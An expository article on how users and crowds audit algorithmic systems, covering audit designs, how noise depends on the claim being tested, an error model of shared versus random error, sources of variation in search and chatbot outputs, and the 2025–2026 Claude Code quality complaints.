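# Signal and Noise in Algorithm Audits by Users and Crowds

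## User audits and the meaning of signal and noise

An algorithm audit tests whether an algorithmic system behaves harmfully or unfairly by examining its inputs and outputs. The system may be a search engine, a social media feed, a program that sets prices or credit limits, or a chatbot. Auditors from outside the company can rarely read its code, and they would often learn little from the code alone, because the system's behaviour also depends on the data it holds about each person. So they submit inputs such as searches, photographs or made-up customers, then record and analyse the outputs. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) defines an audit as repeatedly querying a system and observing its output in order to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and possible effects.

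In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers randomly assign employers résumés that match in education and experience but carry different names, such as "Emily" or "Lakisha", and compare the replies. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms. They pointed out that a housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, whereas an algorithm audit usually examines one company's system.

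It took no specialist to discover the problem in their opening example. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights with many airlines. Agents and rival companies noticed that the first flight listed was often an American flight that was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. American's president, Robert Crandall, then told the US Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system.

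Most users have no one like Crandall to confirm what they think they saw. A person who finds an insulting search result or a strange price sees it on one device, in one account, at one moment, after a search they chose and with their own expectations. Some of what they see would appear to anyone who used the system, and some of it comes from those circumstances. Audits that rely on ordinary people depend on telling the two apart.

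### Who asks, who collects, who concludes

Sandvig and colleagues described five designs for auditing an algorithm. An auditor can read the source code, ask users what they see or collect their records, send automated queries, run fake accounts ("sock puppets"), or recruit people to use the platform on instruction. They thought recruitment was the most promising, partly because platforms forbid bots and US computer-crime law may punish those who run them, whereas a person paid to run searches is still a genuine user. In their simplest example, researchers pay people around the world a small sum to run fixed searches and save the results, so that location varies and nobody is deceived. This is a crowd-driven audit, in which many people carry out tasks or supply data under a design set by an organiser. Here the organiser picks the searches and decides what the results mean.

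Seven years later, *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) described a less organised kind of audit. It gathered 15 cases in which people ran into harmful algorithmic behaviour during ordinary use and investigated it. In one, Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic image cropping favoured white faces over Black ones, posted test pictures, and answered one another with evidence and counter-evidence. Shen and her co-authors distinguish this from crowdwork because nobody assigned the tasks. Hired crowdworkers complete separate subtasks, often without a clear idea of where the audit is heading, while everyday auditors decide its course themselves. An audit is user-driven when ordinary users choose what to test and interpret what they find. These users need not lack technical knowledge. One of the 15 cases began when Sweeney, a professor of government and technology,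 searched on Google and found an advertisement linking her own name to an arrest record.

In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues introduced a hybrid approach in which the user picks the topic and writes the report, while the researchers supply the dataset of outputs to examine. They wanted people without technical training to lead audits of whole systems, which normally requires labelling thousands of outputs by hand, so they built a tool that predicts a person's judgments from a small number of labels. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), Lam wanted these users to reach "broad systematic claims" that could persuade developers to act, which most complaints fail to do.

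| Type of audit | Who sets the question | Who gathers the data | Who draws the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-driven audit (Sandvig and colleagues) | The organiser | Paid or volunteer participants, on instruction | The organiser |
| Everyday audit (Shen and colleagues) | Users, often after a chance encounter | Users, in daily use and in tests they invent | Users, often by arguing in public |
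| End-user audit (Lam and colleagues) | The user, about a system the researchers chose | The researchers, with a few labels from the user | The user, in a report to the developer |

Other classifications of user audits are coarser or finer. The legal scholar Hacohen (2023), in *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing*, distinguishes only between audits that users drive and audits in which users assist someone else. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, prefer a spectrum, from designs in which a company's staff guide and constrain what users do to designs in which users take the initiative. The spectrum fits real cases better because some fall between the two types. Customers of Booking.com noticed that its hotel ratings did not match the scores they expected, and a researcher who had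 met the same fault as a customer later ran a formal audit to get firmer evidence. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a recent system for evaluating language models, also falls in between because it collects people's natural conversations, as data donation projects do, but also uses each user's purpose and verdict as evidence.

### Why auditors need users at all

For a long time, auditors excluded real users from their audits. *Why am I seeing this* (2024), a paper on audits of content recommendations, explains that auditors wanted control. Unlike a person, a script sends the same query in the same way every time.

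The drawback of that control is that a script tests only what its author thought of. Shen and her co-authors describe a product team that spent many months finding and reducing gender and racial bias in its image-captioning system. After its release, users complained about a wide range of problems the team had never examined, such as captions that labeled mosques, synagogues and other religious buildings as "churches". Because the team was testing for gender and racial bias, even ten times as many photographs of men and women would not have revealed this error, but a user who attends a synagogue could spot it without any special method.

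Some behaviour also appears only once people use a system. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and within 24 hours of its release it was producing racist and misogynistic messages. Users had talked to it in ways its makers had not foreseen, so tests before release could not have included those conversations.

Because there are so many users, they also catch faults that a careful team misses. Suppose a photo app produces a grotesque label once in every 100,000 pictures. A team that checks 10,000 pictures before release has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If users then upload a million pictures, about ten will carry the label. Screenshots of those ten can circulate widely while the other 999,990 pictures go by without incident. The screenshots would look the same if the fault were common, so they don't show how often it occurs.

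Companies have noticed that user reports are valuable but hard to use. Twitter ran a public contest in 2021 to find harmful bias in its cropping algorithm, and OpenAI invited users to report problem outputs from ChatGPT. Yet Deng et al. (2025) observed that little is known about how to help users produce audits that developers can act on, and built a system called WeAudit to support user auditors.

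### Signal and noise depend on the claim

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, describe separating signal from noise as a recognised difficulty for user and crowd approaches generally. They note that users are seldom technical experts and can check a theory about the system only by trying more inputs and looking at more outputs. Some bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report faults, use experts to screen the reports. DeVos and colleagues are wary of copying this uncritically, because screening involves judgment and what looks like noise may be a real disagreement between social groups.

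Wu and Xian (2024), in *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems*, attribute the noise in user audits to three situational factors: the user's environment, the context of use, and individual bias. The environment is technical and includes the device, location, time, account history and software version. The context of use is what the user was trying to do, which inputs they chose, and what they did before and after. Individual bias is how a user's expectations, experience and threshold for harm affect what they notice, conclude and report.

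These factors correspond roughly to the division of labour in an audit. Whoever gathers the data supplies the environment, whoever sets the question chooses the inputs and therefore much of the context of use, and whoever draws the conclusion sets the threshold for harm. In a crowd-driven audit, the organiser fixes the searches and judges the results by one standard, so the remaining differences are mainly between the participants' phones, locations and accounts. In an everyday audit, all three factors vary at once, and nobody has recorded how. DeVos and her co-authors saw this affect interpretation when they asked participants to judge another person's report of gender bias on YouTube. The group wanted to know that person's gender, age, search history and advertising settings, and whether the browser was in private mode.

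Wu and Xian write that a tool for user audits should not minimise noise for the sake of scientific robustness, since a report from a single harmed person has value whether or not anyone can reproduce it. A page later, however, they promise that their own tool's summaries will filter noise out. Both statements can be right, but only if noise is defined relative to something, most naturally the audit claim, which is the exact statement that the audit is meant to support. Signal is then variation in the observations that bears on the claim, and noise is variation that does not bear on it and can hide or imitate a finding. For example, a report nobody can reproduce is excellent evidence that a harm occurred but poor evidence that it occurs often.

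Personalisation can be noise in one audit and signal in another. Sandvig and his co-authors cite a study by Edelman in which Google always placed its own health service first for health-related searches. Suppose a group of volunteers wants to check whether a search engine does this for everybody. The engine adapts results to each person's history, and the resulting differences are noise because a volunteer who visits one medical site every day may see it at the top whatever rule the engine applies to its own products. If the volunteers instead want to know whether people with different histories receive different medical information, the same differences in the same saved pages are the signal.

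The YouTube report is harder because what counts as noise depends on the claim being tested. Suppose women and men tend to watch different videos, and YouTube recommends more of whatever a person has watched. If the claim is that women see fewer videos about investing than men do, viewing history helps produce that difference, and an auditor who removed its influence would remove part of the signal. But viewing history is noise if the claim is that YouTube bases recommendations on a user's recorded gender, because it can produce the same pattern even when YouTube doesn't use gender. An auditor therefore has to choose a claim before deciding what to hold constant. Much of the disagreement over user audits comes from people who have different claims in mind without noticing.

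### One photo label and five claims

In late June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a computer programmer in Brooklyn, posted a screenshot from Google's new Photos app. The app sorts pictures by what it recognises in them, and it had grouped photographs of him and a friend, both Black, under the heading "Gorillas". Shen and her co-authors list the case as an everyday audit. It supports at least five claims of very different strength.

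The weakest is an occurrence claim, which here is that the app put this label on these photographs, in this account, on this day. A screenshot is decent evidence for this, and Google removed any doubt by apologising. Occurrence is sometimes harder to establish. In the study by DeVos and colleagues, one participant looking at a report about pierced earrings was not sure that an algorithm had produced the display, because it might have been a company's advertisement for earrings it sold.

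In a capability claim, an auditor infers from an event that the app can do this when working as its makers built it. One genuine case is enough to refute the statement that the app never labels people this way. Harm doesn't require a pattern either, since, as DeVos and colleagues point out, harmful behaviour can consist of a single picture with a single caption. Showing that a system cannot do something takes far more evidence. If an auditor tries 300 photographs and none gets an offensive label, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a hundred, because at that rate about one in twenty sets of 300 would contain no offensive labels. In general, after *n* trials with no offensive label, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

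A system's capabilities are specific to a version. Google removed the "gorilla" tag the day after the complaint, according to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database. Eight years later, The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) found that both companies' apps still would not find gorillas in users' pictures. A user who tested Google Photos in 2023 and saw no offensive label would have learned very little about whether the underlying software could still confuse Black people with gorillas, because Google had blocked the word.

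A rate claim is that the app does this to a certain share of the pictures it handles. To make one, an auditor needs a denominator, which a screenshot doesn't provide. Alciné tried his other pictures and reported that only those with this one friend got the label. However many labeled pictures there were, they showed the same two people, probably with the same phone and on a few occasions, so they are much closer to one observation than to dozens. Sandvig and his co-authors make the general point with a YouTube trend from 2012, in which some women drew viewers by posting videos with revealing thumbnails as "replies" to popular news clips. YouTube could recommend one such video to one viewer for any number of reasons. It becomes a problem for public life if YouTube does so widely, and no single viewer can see that.

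Most readers of the story also took away a comparison claim, that the app does this more to one group than to another. Google's Yonatan Zunger, quoted in ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015), said that the company had also had "problems with people of all races being labelled as dogs". Neither the screenshot nor this reply settles the claim. To compare groups, an auditor would need error rates for Black and white people from similar photographs, and would first have to decide which errors to count. Critics objected to the label's racist connotations, as the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reported. An audit that counts every animal label as the same kind of mistake could find equal error rates and still miss that harm.

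Ten years later, in PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), a writer complained that Apple's app had misidentified his late grandmother, a Black woman from Ghana, as a dog. A second case, at a second company, is a good reason to measure how often such errors occur. It still doesn't give an error rate for either group, because people rarely write articles about photos that were identified correctly.

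Finally, users make a causal claim when they attribute the behaviour to a particular feature, such as the skin colour of the people in the picture rather than the lighting, the camera angle or the other photographs in the album. About two hours after Alciné's post, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, Zunger asked Alciné for permission to examine his account data to work out how the error had happened. The company could see the app's behaviour as plainly as Alciné could but still did not know the cause. Wu and Xian warn that users may blame a feature that played no part and so lead engineers to investigate the wrong cause.

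The sound way for an outsider to show a cause is to change one feature and keep the rest the same, or to assign versions at random, as with the résumés. Without that step, Sandvig and his co-authors point out, a finding that a disadvantaged group gets worse search results might have a variety of causes. People often combine the comparison and causal claims in public argument, but the two should be kept separate. The entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson found that the credit limit on his Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although she had the better credit score and they filed joint tax returns. Their case establishes that this happened to one couple. Showing that women get lower limits would require data from many couples, and even that would not be enough to show that sex is the reason.

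In *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) review the audit literature for its use under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create. They classify studies by purpose and arrive at a similar grouping. They place user-driven audits with journalism, as studies that uncover risks nobody knew about, sometimes from as little as one person's story. Controlled experiments on inputs show which inputs affect a system's behaviour. Other studies measure how large a risk is, typically after someone has uncovered it.

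Sandvig and his co-authors wrote that a single instance of trial and error cannot satisfy the public interest in scrutiny, while Shen and her co-authors wrote that ordinary users find problems that formal audits miss. These positions are compatible because Sandvig's group was thinking mostly of rates and comparisons, and Shen's was thinking of discovery, for which one alert user may be enough.

### A model of the error

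For claims that involve a quantity, it helps to write each observation as a sum:

observation = true behaviour + environment + context + judgment + random error

"True behaviour" is whatever the claim is about, such as the price a website quotes an ordinary visitor for a hotel room. The environment term is how much this user's device, location or account changes the result. The context term is how much the user's activity and choice of inputs change it, and the judgment term is how much the user's reading and recording of the result change it. Random error is all remaining variation between observations that has no pattern, such as a price that changes as rooms sell.

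Each of the three middle terms can behave in two ways when an auditor averages many observations. If one user's phone pushes the price up and the next user's pushes it down, independently, the pushes largely cancel, and they act just like random error. If they all push the same way, averaging leaves them untouched. So the sum reduces to three parts: the true value, a shared error that every observation carries, and a random error that differs between them. Call the shared error *b* and the typical size of the random error (its standard deviation) *s*. The average of *n* observations is then off by *b* plus whatever is left of the random error, which shrinks to about *s*/√*n*. The two combine by squares, and the typical, or root-mean-square, error of the average is:

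√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

Suppose volunteers record the price of the same hotel room, each with a typical random error of 10 dollars. They all use the company's phone app, which takes 3 dollars off, but the claim is about the ordinary website price. With 100 volunteers, the typical error of their average is √(9 + 1), or about 3.16 dollars. With 10,000, it is √(9 + 0.01), or about 3.00 dollars. Having a hundred times as many volunteers reduces the error by only 16 cents because averaging does not remove the effect of the app discount.

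| Observations | Random error left in the average | Typical error of the average | How often a 95% interval contains the true price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.44 | 94% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 4.36 | 84% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 3.16 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 3.00 | practically never |

The right-hand column is the one to worry about. Statisticians usually report an average with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that ought to contain the true value 95 times in 100. The usual formula for that range includes only the random error. As observations accumulate the range closes in, but around the wrong number. Ten volunteers would report a wide range that usually includes the right price. Ten thousand would report a price to within about 20 cents and be wrong by 3 dollars. (The percentages assume that the random errors follow the familiar bell curve.)

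In this example, the shared error becomes the larger of the two after only 12 observations. After that, reducing the 3-dollar shared error helps more than recruiting more volunteers. If the organiser could halve the shared error, perhaps by getting half the volunteers to use the website, 100 observations would have a typical error of about 1.80 dollars, much lower than even 10,000 observations could achieve with the original shared error.

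Whether an error is random or shared often depends on recruitment. Suppose the phone app is no longer a factor, but prices differ from city to city by a typical 3 dollars for reasons outside the claim. If a hundred volunteers all live in one city, they share that city's difference, and the typical error is again about 3.16. If they each live in a different city, the differences mostly cancel, and the typical error drops to about 1.04. Audits that spread through a single online community are vulnerable to shared errors because its members may live in the same places, use the same devices and have heard the same theory of what is going on.

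When an audit compares two groups, an error that affects both equally cancels when the auditor subtracts one average from the other. Suppose 100 women and 100 men record the price. If everyone uses the phone app, the 3-dollar discount cancels, and the typical error of the difference is only about 1.41 dollars. If only the men use it, the audit will tend to find that women pay 3 dollars more, even if the company ignores sex. A standard significance test would detect this false gap a little more than half the time with 100 people in each group, and almost every time with 10,000 in each. Unlike random error, which mostly hides real differences, error shared by only one group creates false ones, and a larger crowd makes them look more convincing.

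Users' judgments can share an error as easily as their phones can. Sandvig and his co-authors give the example of surveys that ask people whether they voted in the last election. Many who did not vote say they did because it is the respectable answer, and in some surveys this kind of pressure has produced error rates as high as 50 per cent when answers are compared with measured behaviour. Asking more people does not help, because they feel the same pressure. An audit that asks users to recall what a platform did to them runs the same risk, so Sandvig and his co-authors recommend screenshots, saved pages and browser plug-ins over memory. These records avoid errors of recall, but users still choose when to take a screenshot.

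The sum simplifies in two ways. It treats the terms as separate, but on real platforms they interact. For example, search history may matter a great deal when a person is logged in and not at all when they are logged out. The sum also assumes that there is one true value, which is reasonable for the price of a room but may not be for whether a joke is offensive. If there is no single true value, the judgment term includes real differences of opinion as well as mistakes.

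### Reliability and validity

Two older terms from measurement theory, reliability and validity, follow from this model. An audit is reliable to the extent that repeating it in the same way gives the same answer. It is valid, for a particular claim, to the extent that the answer is true of what the claim is about. Random error reduces reliability, while shared error reduces validity without affecting reliability.

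The audit with 10,000 phone users is therefore extremely reliable. If it were repeated with 10,000 new phone users, the two averages would usually agree to within 30 cents. But it is not a valid measure of the website's ordinary price, and no number of repetitions under the same design would reveal that, because each would reproduce the same 3-dollar error. The same figures are both reliable and valid for the claim that app users pay a certain price, because the discount is then part of the true behaviour.

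Auditors can check reliability within an audit by repeating observations and measuring how much they vary. To check validity, they need something from outside the audit: a record of the device and account behind each observation, a second group that differs in one known respect, or a baseline. Panigutti and colleagues recommend baselines such as profiles that never interact with the content, to show how much results fluctuate on their own. A user who posts one startling screenshot usually has none of these. An occurrence or capability claim may need only proof that the screenshot is genuine, but the lack of a baseline matters if the user claims that "it always does this" or "it does this to women".

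## How the user's environment changes what is observed

Two identical requests sent to the same system at the same moment can return different answers, so auditors need to measure this variation before they can tell what a user's phone or account contributes. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) recruited 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts to run a list of searches. They controlled for time, location, servers and the noise between identical requests. They attributed the remaining differences, which affected 11.7 per cent of results on Google and 15.8 per cent on Bing, to personalisation.

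### Differences between users

Search engines mostly infer location from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and roughly where it is. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024) compared YouTube search in the United States and South Africa using bots run from California, Paris and Cape Town, all with the GPS coordinates of Paris. The results still differed from place to place, so YouTube was using the IP address. Switching off location on a phone may therefore have no effect on what a user sees.

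Chatbots differ in which location signals affect their sources. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, sent 300 questions, each twice, to ChatGPT and Gemini from several places through APIs, the connections that software developers use. Their score for the effect of location is the overlap in cited websites between two identical requests minus the overlap between requests from two different places, so zero means that changing the location alters the sources no more than repeating the request does. ChatGPT's sources changed with the city that an application declared, but not with the network. Gemini's sources changed with the country of the network, and declared coordinates had no effect. Between countries, Gemini scored 0.43 for questions like "best plumber near me" and 0.23 for questions like "best robot vacuum", where few users would suspect that location matters.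 If fifty Canadian volunteers asked Gemini about vacuum cleaners, they would all see a Canadian answer, and comparing their answers would not reveal this.

The evidence conflicts on whether a user's device affects search results. Hannák and colleagues found no effect of browser or operating system beyond the noise, whereas *Evaluating Web Search Engines Results for Personalization and User Tracking* (2022) reports that different browsers display different results. The search engines may have changed between the two studies.

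The route of access matters more clearly with chatbots. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same test questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the chat website and the API. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The companies do not disclose whether both routes use exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from a difference in models. An auditor cannot simply correct for the route, because its effect can reverse from one model to the next. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held long conversations about conspiracies and delusions and found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through the API as through the chat interface. With ChatGPT-5, the chat interface was worse. A researcher who checks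 a user's complaint through the API may be testing a system that behaves differently from the one the user complained about.

Account history has had less effect on search results than many people assume. Hannák and colleagues ran 120 queries from accounts they had created with different profiles, search histories, clicks and browsing habits. Only being logged in and the IP address measurably changed the results. This finding is about search engines of the 2010s and may not apply to a chatbot that stores memories of earlier conversations.

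A user's previous query can also affect the results. Hannák and colleagues searched from Boston for "hawaii" and immediately afterwards for "urban outfitters", a clothing shop, and got shops in Hawaii as well as Boston. They called this the carry-over effect. For *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024), a researcher in Cambridge, England, searched for pizza places, then for train tickets to Manchester, then for pizza again, and a Manchester result appeared among the pizza places. It also appeared in the browser's incognito mode, which many users assume is unaffected by earlier searches, but was gone ten minutes later. In *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization*, Hoang (2015) left 11 minutes between searches to avoid the carry-over effect.

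### Differences the company introduces

Search companies update their indexes constantly, so a results page can change overnight for everyone. Chatbots also change, often without notice. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API model twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 models and model versions. They tracked the probabilities of the first word of the reply and found 37 suspected changes.

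The effect of time of day is harder to establish. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, believed its quality was worst during American business hours. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the programmer Ben Vanik (posting as benvanik, 2026) tested this on logs by estimating how much text the model produced while reasoning. Up to March 7, the median was 553 characters in working hours and 607 outside them. After that, it was 589 in working hours and 485 outside, which is the opposite of what users believed. The best single hour, 1 a.m., was based on 13 observations.

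Large services run on many servers, and results can depend on which one responds. Hannák and colleagues found that different Google data centres could return different results for the same query, probably because their copies of the index were out of sync. Hoang sent every search to one fixed Google address to avoid this, a step ordinary users are unlikely to think of.

In an A/B test, two users can accurately report opposite things. In April 2026, some people saw a pricing page on which Anthropic's 20-dollar plan no longer included Claude Code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reported that the company's head of growth later said this was a test on about 2 per cent of new sign-ups. In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a growing share of its traffic. Vanik's logs appear to show one, in which Claude Code stopped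 displaying the model's reasoning. The reasoning was missing from 1.5 per cent of the logged blocks on March 5, 58 per cent on March 8, and all of them from March 12. Some rollouts are public. In its release notes for Claude Code, for example, Anthropic describes a Windows feature as "progressively rolling out" and tells users how to switch it on.

Language models also add randomness on purpose. At each step the model gives every candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word) a score *z*, and the software draws one at random with probability

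P(*i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is a setting called temperature. If only two candidates are in play and their scores differ by 2, the likelier one comes up 88 per cent of the time at *T* = 1 and 98 per cent at *T* = 0.5. Chauvin and colleagues explain that the scores themselves also fluctuate, because servers process a request in a batch with other people's requests and may send the next one to a different chip. The effect on answers can be large. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT the same "near me" question twice from the same declared city, the two answers had only 23 per cent of the recommended businesses in common.

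Finally, chat products come with instructions and settings that users rarely see, such as the system prompt, which is text that the company places before the user's message. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which an altered system prompt shaped the answers that users received from Grok, the chatbot on X. Grok's developer blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Outsiders have trouble reconstructing these instructions and settings. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated system prompts to their API requests, the average size of the gap between the API and the chat website only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4.

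| Source of variation | Can the user see it? | Error across many users |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The place, but not how the system infers it | Shared if all live in one country or city, otherwise mostly random |
| Device and access route | Yes | Shared if all use the same app |
| Account history | Partly, but not its influence | Random among strangers, shared among people with similar habits |
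| Previous query | Yes, though the connection is easy to miss | Random in everyday use, shared if an organiser gives everyone the same list in the same order |
| Time | The clock, but not a silent update | Random if tests are spread out, shared if everyone tests on the same evening |
| Different servers | No | Random if requests scatter, shared if they reach the same data centre |
| A/B test | Only by comparing screens with others | Random between users, but usually constant for each user |
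| Staged rollout | Sometimes, from release notes | Random at first, shared once everyone has the change |
| Random sampling | Only by repeating the request | Random |
| Hidden instructions and defaults | Defaults sometimes, instructions rarely | Shared by everyone on that product and version |

The natural way for a user to check a strange result is to try again. This reveals whether the result came from random sampling, but not whether it came from an A/B test, because the user stays in the same test group and will keep getting the same result.

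### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In March 2026, programmers began to complain that Claude Code had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on April 23, traced the complaints to three changes the company had made.

| Change | In effect | Whom it reached | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to shorten long waits | March 4 to April 7 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | The tool seemed less intelligent |
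| A bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions with those two models that had sat idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| An instruction to write at most 25 words between actions and usually 100 at the end | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The first change did not affect programmers who had set the effort level by hand, and those who never left a session idle for an hour could not have encountered the deletion bug. On April 13, none of the three changes affected anyone with an up-to-date version. A user who wrote that day that Claude Code was fine again and another who wrote on April 17 that it was ruined could both have been right. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation".

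The company's engineers had started investigating in early March, but at first they could not tell the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Neither the staff's own use of the tool nor the company's tests reproduced the problems. One reason is that many staff used a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the tool displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. They needed more than a week to confirm the cause. The word limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3 per cent drop on one test only when they deleted lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

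Anthropic credited the solution to users who had sent reports through the tool's feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. It did not say how many such reports and examples there were among the general complaints.

Some users published measurements. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed a public report in early April using Vanik's data analysis. The report covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 actions by the tool. Up to February 12, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit. Between March 8 and March 23, it read 2.0, and a third of its edits were to files it had not recently read.

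This is far better evidence than a complaint from memory, but it shows the change more clearly than its causes. The write-up linked the decline to the disappearance of the displayed reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this had altered only the display. He pointed instead to the lower effort default and to a change on February 9 that let the model decide how long to think. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* judged that the reported symptoms closely matched Anthropic's three causes. The dates match less well, since reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 a week later, before any of the three changes, and had only slipped to 2.2 by the week of March 9. The February 9 change or a change in the work could explain the early fall. The write-up also reports that a script that caught phrases such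 as "good stopping point" went off 173 times after March 8 and never before, but this comparison deserves caution because someone wrote the script in response to those phrases starting to appear.

Many users were furious by the time Anthropic explained itself. Nolan reports that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later that it had made some of the changes for their benefit. Several users said they felt "gaslit". Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at another company, wrote that the episode made people question the quality of their own work. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in code quality, and he called the month's wait "crummy". Others suspected Anthropic of saving computing power, which it denied. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded in *An update on recent Claude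 Code quality reports* that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

### The faults of August and September 2025, and Codex

Anthropic had a similar problem the summer before, when three faults in its servers overlapped. These too looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates it from August 5 to September 4 and records that it affected a small percentage of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, with a rise from August 29. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. Another fault put odd characters or broken code into some answers. The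 third, on Google's TPU chips, made the system pick poorer output more often than it should have.

How long the routing fault affected users depended on where they bought access. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues* reports that Anthropic fixed its own service on September 4, but the fix was not complete until September 16 for customers of Google's cloud and September 18 for customers of Amazon's.

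Anthropic's tests again missed the decline. Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so the final answer could still pass. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Detailed user reports helped isolate the faults here too.

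A researcher checking complaints through the API might have caught the 2025 faults, which were in the servers and affected both the API and the chat product. The 2026 faults were in the product built around the model and did not affect the API, so the same researcher would have found nothing and might have told users that they were imagining things.

OpenAI had a shorter episode with Codex, its rival to Claude Code. AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that on May 15, 2026, the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, acknowledged that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 perform worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours. The next day he said they were fixed. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes the company's inquiry into complaints about an earlier model, GPT-5-Codex. Users said that tasks were taking much longer, although response times had improved by the company's own figures. In a few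 of the sessions that users had sent in, however, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits.

### How a real fault disappears in an average

Suppose a coding tool succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks, and a change cuts this to 60 per cent for a tenth of its users. Their failure rate doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, but the overall success rate falls by only 2 points, to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78 per cent.

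To detect the drop, the company compares a sample of tasks from before the change with one from after it. Suppose it uses the usual 5 per cent significance level and wants 80 per cent power, meaning that it would detect a real drop of this size four times in five. A common rule of thumb for the number of observations needed in each period is

*n* ≈ 16 *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *d* is the difference between the two success rates and *p* is the midpoint between them. For the whole user base, *d* is 0.02 and *p* is 0.79, so the company needs roughly 6,600 observations per period. Within the affected tenth, *d* is 0.20 and *p* is 0.70, and 84 are enough. If the change reached only 2 per cent of users, as in the pricing test, the company would need about 161,000 observations from the whole user base, because the required number grows roughly with the square of the dilution.

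Public monitoring projects work with far smaller samples. MarginLab, which tracks Claude Code independently, runs 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must be about 13.8 points to be statistically significant on one day's runs, and 2.3 points on 1,400 runs. Collecting 6,600 runs at 50 a day would take more than four months. If each task starts a new session, more runs would not have exposed the deletion bug, because no session would sit idle for an hour.

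The same arithmetic explains why complaints look confusing. Suppose 100,000 users each attempt ten tasks. With the tool working normally, about 3,300 of them would see at least half their tasks fail by chance. After the change, about 6,600 would. Complaints might double while the average failure rate barely moved, and nearly half of the users with that many failures would be outside the affected group. Most other users would truthfully report that everything was fine. Inconsistent reports are therefore no evidence that nothing is wrong, because a fault that affects a small share of users produces them, but they don't prove a fault either, because chance can also produce them.

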